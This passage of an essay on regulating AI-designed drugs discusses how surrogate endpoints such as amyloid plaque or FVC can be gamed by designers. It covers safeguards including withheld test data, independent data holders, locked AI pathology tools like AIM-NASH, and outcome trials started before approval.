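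The answer probably differs by disease. Designing HIV drugs to lower viral load should do little harm, because it is hard to lower viral load without helping the patient. Amyloid plaque in Alzheimer's disease is a much more vulnerable surrogate, because a designer can improve plaque removal in the laboratory, and several antibodies that removed a lot of plaque produced little or no clear benefit.

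### Safeguards for AI-designed drugs

One safeguard is to keep some measurements and outcome data away from the people and programs that design the drug. AIM-NASH's developers did this when they set aside some slides for a final test. A drug company could similarly choose a molecule with one set of tests and judge it with another. By this standard, a company that used aging clocks to find a target should not rely on similar clocks to evaluate the drug. Epstein and Niazi propose that any model used to support approval be tested against patient outcomes, not only against other models. They also want reviewers to see the model's training data and known failures.

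Keeping test data back is hard to sustain, because designers learn something about how to pass the reserved tests each time they see a result. The tests gradually become another target. An independent body could slow this process by holding the data and reporting only whether a model passed.

Measurements made by AI need an additional rule because the software can change. The EMA's acceptance of AIM-NASH covers only the current, locked version, and major changes may require a new qualification. Locking makes trials comparable, but it also gives drug designers a fixed set of quirks to exploit if they start choosing drugs by the tool's scores. Having pathologists independently read a random sample of slides from each trial would catch crude errors at little cost.

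Regulators could also require a surrogate to be validated again for each new mechanism, but the first drug of each kind would then need a full outcome trial before approval. A more workable version would let the surrogate support accelerated approval for such a drug but not traditional approval. Epstein and Niazi's principle lends some support to this approach. They would have FDA state what uncertainty each trial is meant to resolve, and accept models or smaller studies only where those can resolve it. They think a drug aimed at a target that nobody has tested in people needs a real trial.

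Starting the outcome trial before approval is the most dependable safeguard, because it doesn't depend on predicting how the surrogate will fail. FDA can already require this for accelerated approvals. In the illustration, however, tuning raises the number of drugs that pass from 420 to 900, and each would need an outcome trial. Enrolling patients faster and testing several drugs against one shared placebo group would help, but regulators might still have to limit how many drugs they approve on a surrogate at once.

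The requirement also does not apply to drugs that get traditional approval on a surrogate. Nerandomilast got traditional approval based on FVC, and rentosertib could too if FDA accepted the same measure. No one would then be required to test whether blocking TNIK helps patients live longer.
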